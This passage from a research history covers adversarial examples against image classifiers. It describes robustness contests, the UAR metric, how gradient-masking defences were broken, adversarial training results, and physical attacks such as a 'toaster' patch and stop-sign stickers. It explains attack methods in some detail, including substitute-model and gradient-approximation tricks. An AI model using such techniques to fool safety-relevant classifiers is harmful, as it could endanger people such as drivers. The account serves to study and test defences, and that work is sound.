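The winning defence used TRADES, which trains a model to be accurate on ordinary images and to give very similar images the same answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports about 2,000 submissions, and says that attackers needed changes 11.41% larger, on average, to fool the winner than to fool the runner-up. More than 60 teams took part, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack. Most of the winning models used some version of ensemble adversarial training, and denoisers were "notably absent", although one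 had won the year before. The organisers and several participants later described the challenge in *Adversarial vision challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020).

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge

Both competitions gave the attacker an image and limited or measured the changes. On 13 September 2018, Google announced a contest with no starting image. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) invited attackers to submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", including photographs, 3D renderings, composites and images generated by a model. Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson of Google built the contest with their colleagues Carlini, Goodfellow and Chiyuan Zhang, and with Christiano of OpenAI.

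The goal was a model that never makes a confident mistake. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) argued in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that such a model would help prevent accidents as well as attacks. If a self-driving car's vision system is confident that the road is clear when someone is standing there, the error is dangerous whether or not an attacker caused it. A home assistant can ask its owner to confirm who should receive a private message, but only if its confidence drops when it mishears the name. The goal also resembles Christiano's wider programme of making AI systems behave acceptably even in the worst case.

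Brown and colleagues also calculated how few images the usual threat model covers. They supposed that an attacker could start from any of 40,152 test photographs and change each pixel by up to 16 steps in either direction. The paper reports that this attacker could reach at most about 1 in 10^4494 of all possible images, but its own formula gives about 1 in 10^47354. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because nearly all possible images are static that no person would call a bird or a bicycle.

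#### The rules

The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people can tell them apart in almost any picture and ordinary machine learning can do so perfectly on ordinary test images, but nobody could easily write rules for it by hand. Attackers could submit any picture, so there was no original label to rely on and people had to judge every image. At least three reviewers had to agree that a picture definitely showed a bird and definitely not a bicycle, or the reverse. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Photorealistic renderings counted, but cartoons, toys and birds riding bicycles did not. Brown and Olsson wanted the contest to be as easy as possible for defenders, and these conditions made the attacks less unrestricted than the name suggests.

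They made the defender's task easier still by letting a model answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". A model could abstain on every picture an attacker sent and still win, but it lost if it gave the wrong label to even one unambiguous picture.

A model that always abstained would be impossible to break but useless, so each defence first had to qualify on a private set of ordinary pictures. It could abstain on up to 20% of them, for example those it was least confident about, and had to label all the others correctly.

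The single-error rule was much harsher than the 2017 scoring, in which even the worst-case figures were averages over 5,000 images. A model that mislabelled one attacked image in a million would have scored almost perfectly in 2017 but lost under this rule. Attackers would also have complete access to each defence, including its parameters and training code.

Under the published proposal, half of the prize money would go to attackers and half to the first defence to survive for 90 days after someone had "staked" it, which meant offering a small reward to anyone who broke it. A review board would choose the most promising defences to stake. A team could also stake its own defence with its own money, which it would get back if nobody broke the model. Every week the organisers would publish the new attacks, and later defences would have to withstand all of them to qualify. Surviving for 90 days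 would have shown that people with full access to the model and a financial incentive had failed to find a confident mistake, though not that none existed. The organisers had not yet set the size of the prize.

#### The warm-up

Before the contest, the organisers held a warm-up to test their software and to check that models could at least beat attacks that did not adapt. It used three fixed attacks:

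- **SPSA:** 1,000 images with small changes under the maximum norm.
- **Spatial grid:** 1,000 rotated and shifted images, which the organisers found by trying many positions.
- **Boundary attack:** 100 images with small changes by L2 distance. This attack sees only the model's final answers and works by moving along the boundary between two labels.

Brown and colleagues expected some worthless defences to do well here, and they wrote one in a few lines of code to demonstrate. It added random noise to each image and reported every label as 0 or 1. The noise kept shifting the boundary that the boundary attack follows, and the rounded output, a form of gradient masking, left SPSA no slope to measure. The defence did not work against rotations and shifts, because an attacker can find those by brute force alone.

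The project page on GitHub lists the leading entries. All figures are accuracy at 80% coverage, which means that a model could leave a fifth of the images unanswered:

| Model | Submitted by | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Spatial grid | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
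| TRADESv2 | Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Google Brain | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle images | Google Brain | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

Common corruptions are ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur, so that column is not one of the three attacks. The two Google Brain models had no defence. They labelled nearly all ordinary pictures correctly but got less than 10% right under either pixel attack, even though they could abstain.

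A second leaderboard, for two classes of MNIST digits, lists only Google Brain's baselines. One baseline used the kind of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had proposed. It scored 100% on clean digits, 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against the other two attacks.

TRADESv2, a successor to the method that had won the Adversarial Vision Challenge, nearly beat the bird-or-bicycle warm-up after four months. Two people submitted the entry with the perfect score 15 months after the launch. One of them, Uesato, had helped introduce SPSA as an attack on neural networks.

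#### Did the prize contest open?

The full contest apparently never launched. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* reproduces the project page as it stood in July 2024. A status note on the page from April 2020 says the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". The page still invited entries to the warm-up and listed no staked defences or prizes. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* still gave 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the project's code.

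The project page has no explanation of what happened. By then the project had moved from Google's GitHub account to Open Philanthropy's, and both engineers who announced it had changed employers, Brown to OpenAI and Olsson to Open Philanthropy. Their departures may have slowed the contest, though that is only a guess. Open Philanthropy lists Olsson as the investigator for a $330,792 grant to Stanford University for research by Dimitris Tsipras on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", which suggests that it still considered the subject relevant to safety.

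The perfect score therefore covers only 2,100 fixed attack images. Nobody found out whether Qin and Uesato's model, or any other, could withstand 90 days of attacks from people free to submit any image.

### OpenAI's test for unforeseen attacks

OpenAI tried a more limited way of going beyond the usual attacks by testing models on kinds of distortion they had not been trained on. Its blog post *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (22 August 2019) introduced a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness). The post still connected this work with safety, and ended by inviting readers interested in "topics in AI Safety" to apply for a job.

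*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) was the accompanying paper. Brown was a co-author, as was Steinhardt, who had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It gives an example of an unforeseen attack in which online advertisers alter the pixels in their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

In a later revision of the paper, Kang and colleagues used eight attacks. Three were norm-bounded, under the maximum norm, the L2 norm and the L1 norm (which adds up the sizes of all the changes). The other five were:

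- **Elastic:** warps the image, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it.
- **JPEG:** changes the compressed form of the image instead of its pixels.
- **Fog:** covers the image with simulated fog.
- **Snow:** adds simulated snowflakes.
- **Gabor:** lays a patterned visual noise over the image.

In each case the attacker adjusts the distortion to cause as much error as possible. Optimised snow, for example, was lighter than random snow but fooled models more effectively.

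For an attack A, the score is:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

- ε₁ to ε₆ are six sizes of distortion, from mild to severe.
- Acc is the accuracy of the model under test against attack A at a given size.
- ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that the researchers achieved at that size by training a standard network on attack A itself.

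The score thus compares a model that was not trained on the attack with models that were. Suppose the tested model's six accuracies are 70%, 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% and 0%, a total of 170. If the specially trained models reach 85%, 80%, 75%, 65%, 50% and 30%, a total of 385, the UAR is 100 × 170/385, or about 44. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as those trained on the attack, but not that it is safe, because the specially trained models also make many mistakes when the distortion is severe.

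Testing only a narrow range of distortion sizes can reverse the conclusion. One model that Kang and colleagues trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist small Elastic distortions but not large ones. So the researchers began testing near the largest size at which a specially trained model did almost as well as an ordinary model does on clean images. They stopped where the specially trained model's accuracy fell below 25% or people could no longer recognise the pictures.

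They then trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adversarial training under the maximum norm, the most popular defence at the time, gave the following results. The last column is the mean UAR over six attacks that these models had not trained on, namely L1 and the five in the list above:

| Largest change in training | Accuracy on clean images | UAR, maximum norm | Mean UAR, unforeseen attacks |
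|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At first, stronger training improved the average score across all kinds of attack. Raising the limit beyond about 8 kept improving the score on the attack used in training, at least up to 16, but lowered the average score on unforeseen attacks. A researcher who tested only under the maximum norm would have picked the model trained at 16, although the model trained at 4 did better against attacks it had not seen.

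Training on L2 attacks worked better, with a mean UAR of up to 50.7, though it helped little against Fog. Training on both norms at once took twice as much computation and raised the mean only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tried AugMix, which trains a model on random mixtures of altered images and uses no attacks. It raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training achieved far higher scores but made the models less accurate on clean images.

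UAR has a built-in weakness because an attack stops being unforeseen once it is in a public benchmark. Kang and colleagues asked researchers not to train on their six test attacks, but nothing enforced this. One response has been to add more attacks. The original blog post suggested four to start with, and *Position* (2024) describes a version by Kaufmann and colleagues with 18. The same paper notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still concentrates on changes too small to see, and that when a defence resists one attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will resist.

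## Did the defences work, and did progress carry over to other problems?

Most of the defences that independent researchers re-tested between 2016 and 2020 failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Adversarial training, the main exception, made image classifiers harder to fool, but it reduced their accuracy and took more computing time. It also gave much less protection against kinds of change that the classifiers had not trained on.

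### How hiding the gradient fails

Gradient masking fails because the model's errors are still there for an attacker with a substitute model to find. OpenAI's 2017 post describes how the attack works:

1. The attacker sends the defended model a set of chosen inputs and records the label it gives to each.
2. They train an ordinary model, with a smooth output, to imitate those labels.
3. They use the substitute's gradient to calculate adversarial examples.
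4. They send these to the defended model, which often mislabels them too.

Suppose an image were a single number between 0 and 1, and the defended model labelled it "airplane" up to 0.62 and "cat" above that. At 0.60 the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker that "cat" is only 0.02 away. An attacker who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 learns that the label changes between 0.6 and 0.7. A smooth curve through those nine results serves as a substitute for the model. It slopes upwards at 0.60 and is halfway between "airplane" and "cat" near 0.65, so the attacker moves to 0.65 and gets "cat". Trial and error would work just as well with one number, but a real photograph has 150,528 numbers and far too many directions to try, so the attacker uses the substitute's gradient to find a good one.

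Defensive distillation failed in this way. Papernot and colleagues had hoped it would make a model respond more smoothly in the directions that attackers usually exploit, but OpenAI's post reported that, like the adversarial training of the time, it mostly hid the gradient. Carlini and Wagner had already published *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* in 2016. Papernot, who had helped invent defensive distillation, and Goodfellow, who had helped invent adversarial training, both co-wrote the post, so they were reporting weaknesses in their own methods.

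### Three rounds of broken defences

Researchers kept publishing defences that a small group of people then broke. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Gilmer and colleagues thought clearer statements about whether the attacker or the defender moves first might have prevented some of these failures, since a detector can learn the statistical pattern of a fixed attack but not that of an attack calculated from the defender's own model.

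Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. They covered all nine whose papers claimed, without a mathematical proof, resistance to attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine hid the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation limits set in each defence's paper.

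They found three ways of hiding the gradient, and a way round each. Some defences put a cleaning step in front of the classifier, such as one that removes noise, and this step had no usable gradient. But a cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can treat the step as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), calculated at z = g(x)

Here x is the image, g is the cleaning step, and f is the classifier. The attacker runs the image through both, works out which changes to the cleaned version would increase the error, and makes those changes to the original. Each round of changes is slightly inaccurate, but the attack succeeds over many rounds.

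Other defences altered each image at random, so a gradient calculated for one alteration was misleading for the next, but an attacker can average the gradient over many alterations. A third group of defences first ran the image through a long, repeated calculation, and the gradient vanished or exploded when calculated back through the steps. Athalye and colleagues got round this by searching only among images that the calculation would leave unchanged.

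Under attack, the six broken defences classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly, and four of them scored 0%. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the papers had also proposed adding. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, still classified 55% correctly. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying idea gives no protection and that imperfections in practice hindered the attack. The two defences that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training.

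Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and an attacker who can see the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who can't. With no limit on the size of the change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image. If results break one of these rules, the attack has probably failed to find changes that would fool the model. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be weaker than first reported.

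Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these tests were also inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

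People who break defences choose which ones to attack, so these counts don't give a failure rate for the field. The ICLR study comes closest to measuring that rate because it covered every defence of a certain type at one conference.

Carlini was still finding basic errors years later. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he described a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a subset of images, accuracy rose to 100%, though an attack should lower it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

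### What adversarial training achieved

Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradient in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and their attacks did not invalidate its claims. Mądry and colleagues had tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value | 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
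| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, strongest direct attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, strongest attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The MNIST result was impressive, since a normally trained network scored only 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method, the weakest of these attacks. On CIFAR-10, the defended model misclassified more than half of the attacked images, a result Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

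A stronger attack might still have broken these models. To test this, the researchers ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from each dataset. The attacks ended with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other attacks using the gradient would not do much better, though even that many attempts could miss a rare point with much higher loss.

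Adversarial training made networks less accurate on ordinary images, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.8% to 12.7%. It also required larger networks, as small ones trained against the strong attack gave the same answer for every image. Training took longer because it meant running an attack on every image before the network learned from it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the ten-step attack now common in training makes each round take nine times as much computation.

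Training on the one-step attack takes little compute, but when the permitted changes were large, networks learned to handle only the narrow set of examples that this attack produces. They had no resistance to projected gradient descent. That may be why OpenAI's post, published a few months before Mądry and colleagues' paper, was so negative about adversarial training.

A few other defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the guarantee usually covers only changes so small that people would also miss somewhat larger ones, and the method needs much more computation.

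### The toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm-bounded perturbations, such as tiny pixel changes, as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would generalise to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this is good evidence of what he intended. That hope is close to the practice-problem argument for calling the work safety research.

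By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought the hope that progress would carry over to other problems had failed. The best defences, including Mądry and colleagues', essentially optimised the robustness score directly, and their success did not seem to extend to other threat models.

They illustrated this with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which nobody had broken under the rules it was designed for, despite many attempts. They instead let the attacker change an image in any way that left the digit recognisable. They counted every pixel brighter than 0.7 as part of the digit, along with all pixels within two steps of one, and let the attacker change the rest freely. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. A second attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle. It took a median of six attempts before the model made a mistake.

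Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised, since Mądry and colleagues had trained the model only against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The experiment does not refute any claim Mądry and colleagues made for their defence, but it shows why improving that defence further would not have helped here. The background changes were so large that a norm limit wide enough to include them would also let an attacker turn one digit into another, making the original label wrong.

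Some robustness did carry over to other attacks, so "did not generalise" is too strong a summary of the evidence. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST model kept significant resistance to L2 attacks, although Gilmer and colleagues cite later work by Sharma and Chen in which small changes under other norms fooled it. Kang and colleagues also found some carry-over to unfamiliar attacks in their UAR tests. Solving the toy problem therefore helped somewhat with related problems, but it did not produce a classifier that recognises digits the way people do.

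In a note to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow still defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might later matter for security if it taught researchers something fundamental about neural networks.

### Why is the problem so hard?

OpenAI's post gave two reasons why it is hard to defend against adversarial examples. First, finding an adversarial example means solving a complicated optimisation problem, and nobody has good theoretical tools to describe that problem, so it is hard to prove that a defence rules such examples out. Second, a defended model has to give good answers for every possible input, although it will only receive a tiny fraction of them.

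*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier paper by Gilmer and colleagues, explains the second reason geometrically. It uses artificial data on high-dimensional spheres, where even a tiny error rate means that almost every point is close to a misclassified one.

Suppose a model classifies points on a sphere and gets one in 100 million wrong, and its mistakes all lie in a single round patch, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points. On an ordinary globe, a typical point is about 90 degrees from the patch. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, it is only about 14 degrees away, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Doubling that distance would require reducing the error rate to about two in 10^30.

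For this data set, the only way to make a model much more robust is to reduce its ordinary error rate enormously. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained were already nearly as robust as their error rates allowed. Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody has shown such a tight link for real images, and Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that there isn't one. On MNIST, adversarial training made the network much more robust even though its error rate on ordinary digits rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

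Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples arise from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing. In their best-known experiment, the researchers altered images so that a network would classify, say, a dog as a cat, labelled them "cat", and trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images. The new network did surprisingly well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about cats.

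If this is right, adversarial training should push networks towards the features that people use. There is some evidence that it does, but a gap remains. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. This is less bad than it sounds, because each choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers, so their average had to be about 50%.

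The comparison is fairer with 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people. This suggests that either robust training does not remove all the non-human features, or those features are only part of the explanation.

### Where image robustness stands now

Because AutoAttack's four standard attacks can miss weaknesses, the maintainers of the *RobustBench* leaderboard also invite people to send in results from adaptive attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained models with undefended ones. The most robust model in each category scores as follows:

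| Images and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. The last column overstates how much accuracy models lose by being made robust, because the best undefended models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category.

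On CIFAR-10 this is real progress from Mądry and colleagues' 46%, but most of it came years ago. Carlini showed his audience a graph that rose steadily until 2020 and then flattened. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from about 71% to 74%, and another team reached 75.3%. The leaderboard has no newer models, which may mean that progress has stopped, or only that people have stopped submitting.

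Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data. Their best model already used 300 million artificial images. From the trend, they predicted that accuracy would rise slowly and level off at around 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

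They also tested people on the attacked images in a small study, and estimated that people, too, would score about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so even a model that sees exactly as people do could not get a perfect score. The best model is therefore about 15 points below human performance, rather than the 25 points that separate it from a perfect score. That is still a large gap for a test with only ten kinds of object and a fixed limit on how much the attack can change each picture.

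### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In his talk, Carlini presented this record to alignment researchers as a warning. He said his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on one small problem that any five-year-old can solve. He advised them to choose problems that do not contain the adversarial example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose".

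Carlini thought alignment researchers would find it harder to tell whether they were succeeding. The goal of an image defence is clear: the model should give an altered image the same label as the original. Anyone who can train the model can also attack it by gradient descent, and Carlini said he could usually tell within two days whether such a defence worked. For language models, nobody can write a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb", and text is made of separate words, so an attacker cannot change it smoothly. Carlini expected researchers to claim robustness without defining it, leaving others no reliable way to check.

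His concern extended beyond malicious users. He argued that if a determined attacker cannot get a model to deceive someone, the model will not do so by chance, so attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case. But a model that fails under attack may still behave well as long as nobody attacks it. His warning therefore applies most directly to alignment proposals that need a guarantee for every possible input.

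Carlini also acknowledged that his field may have made its task too hard by giving the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel. Adam Gleave of FAR AI asked whether language models might be easier to defend, because text gives an attacker far fewer options than an image. Carlini agreed that they might be, but he was more concerned that nobody would know when someone had succeeded.

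## Was there a real attacker to defend against?

People who run phishing sites, send spam or stream pirated video try to fool machine learning classifiers. There is much less evidence that they use a model's gradient to calculate small changes to an input, the kind of attack most defence papers studied. The security case for those papers looked strongest between 2016 and 2018, when researchers showed that these attacks could work on real objects in front of a camera.

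### Printed photographs and a toaster sticker

Earlier studies of adversarial examples for neural networks let the attacker feed numbers directly into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether attacks would survive printing and photography. They printed altered and unaltered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They had full access to the model and took the photographs in normal indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page.

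For each attack they used 102 randomly chosen images. When they changed each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Attack | Altered images, fed in directly | Altered images, printed and photographed | Unaltered images, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
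| Least-likely class method | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least-likely class method takes many small steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It was by far the strongest attack when images were fed directly to the model, but the weakest when they were printed and photographed first. Kurakin and colleagues thought that attacks with many steps rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. The simpler one-step attack caused the model to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs, though the model also misclassified a fifth of the photographs of unaltered images.

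A real attacker could choose which image to use. When the researchers kept only altered images that the classifier had already mislabeled with high confidence in digital form, its accuracy on photographs of those made with the one-step attack fell to 5.1%. They also fooled a phone app without using its model to design the attack, but reported no success rate.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that these printed attacks seemed to work only in limited settings, with the picture directly in front of the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that in a similar experiment with six images, ordinary attacks failed after printing, but attacks that took the printing into account often reduced accuracy to zero. A determined attacker can therefore overcome at least some of this difficulty.

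Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made no attempt to keep the change small. They designed a sticker that makes a classifier report "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. When they put it on a table with a banana, a classifier called VGG16 went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". They calculated the sticker by solving:

maximise over p: the average over (x, t, l) of log Pr(y | A(p, x, t, l))

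- p is the patch, and y is the label the attacker wants.
- x is a random photograph, t is a random rotation and change of size, and l is a random position.
- A(p, x, t, l) is the photograph with the patch pasted into it.
- Pr is the probability that the model gives to y.

The patch is designed to work on average across many scenes, so the attacker does not need to know where someone will use it. One person could design it and others could download and print it. The patch worked less well on another company's phone app, where it had some effect only if it filled much of the picture.

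Brown and colleagues pointed out that attackers may not care whether a change is visible, since many systems run without a person checking every input. This strengthened the security case for studying adversarial examples in general, but weakened it for defences that covered only small changes.

### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti or street art, which most people would ignore. They calculated the attack on photographs of signs taken at various distances and angles so that it would work from different positions, and favoured colours a printer could reproduce.

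They first photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. One sticker design fooled the classifier in all 15 photographs and another in 10. Then they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and checked every tenth frame. The better design fooled the classifier in 84.8% of those frames.

These rates are high, but the conditions favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier they had built and had full access to, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random cropping, the success rate fell to 70%. A real car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it.

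*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs. In the largest test since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide signs from four commercial car models without access to the cars' software. The attacks had an effect in only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and substitute model tested. That is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, an attack could work every time against certain functions.

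Part of the explanation may be that once a car detects a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the car every time it might detect it. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works 90% of the time on each, the attack hides the sign only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

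### Five kinds of attacker

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google Brain, argued that most research on defences had little to do with security. They counted well over fifty recent papers that allowed the attacker only norm-bounded perturbations of a random image. They then looked for real situations that would fit each of five sets of rules:

| What the attacker may do | Example |
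|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody could tell | None found |
| Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit anything that does not look suspicious | Getting past face-recognition cameras while guards are watching |
| Submit anything that delivers a certain content | Sending spam or malware |
| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

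In the boxing example, the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen. Attackers may sometimes benefit from being subtle, for instance because subtle changes take longer to notice. But if a subtle change fails, they can try an obvious one, so a defence that stops only subtle changes does not stop them.

The stop sign was perhaps the most common example in the defence papers, and Gilmer and colleagues included a photograph of one that had fallen over. Knocking over a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and against any model. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions never had one.

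This is a strong argument about which attack a vandal would choose, but it is less conclusive about someone who wants to harm only self-driving cars. Human drivers would notice a fallen sign and somebody would probably repair it, while stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months. Those stickers are plainly visible, though, and would not count as small changes under the maximum norm that most defences used.

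Other examples had similar problems. If someone alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, a teller who compares the cheque image with the payment will reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery may work better. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can cover the number plate or spray it with something reflective, which also works when people review the pictures.

### Submitting ordinary images until one fails

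Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who submits unmodified test images until the model gets one wrong. No defence they had surveyed would stop this attack, and many defences make it easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised that rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.8% to 12.7%, so the attacker would need about 8 images on average instead of 21. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure.

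Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed, and the paper includes a short section with his view. He argued that a standard test set often doesn't represent the conditions in which people will use a model. For security, it matters whether errors are easy to find, whether different models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them. Images made with the fast gradient sign method are a tiny share of all possible images, but they fool most undefended models with high probability, so an attacker who knows the method can cause a mistake whenever they like.

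He wanted designers to weigh accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack, based on how often they expected attacks. In the CIFAR-10 figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 7.9 percentage points. It raises accuracy on attacked images by 45.8 points if the undefended network would get all of them wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the training is worthwhile when attacks make up more than 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of the inputs. The paper gives a threshold of 7.1% for a different defence.

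Goodfellow was right that the number of errors is a poor guide to how easily someone can exploit them. But his calculation requires a realistic description of the attacker. If real attackers crop, blur or repaint their images, the 45.8-point gain may not exist.

His other disagreement, about studying small perturbations as basic research, doesn't depend on finding an attacker. His co-authors' position was close to his. They suggested that researchers present such defences as contributions to machine learning rather than to security, because errors are worth removing no matter who finds them.

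### A research problem or a threat

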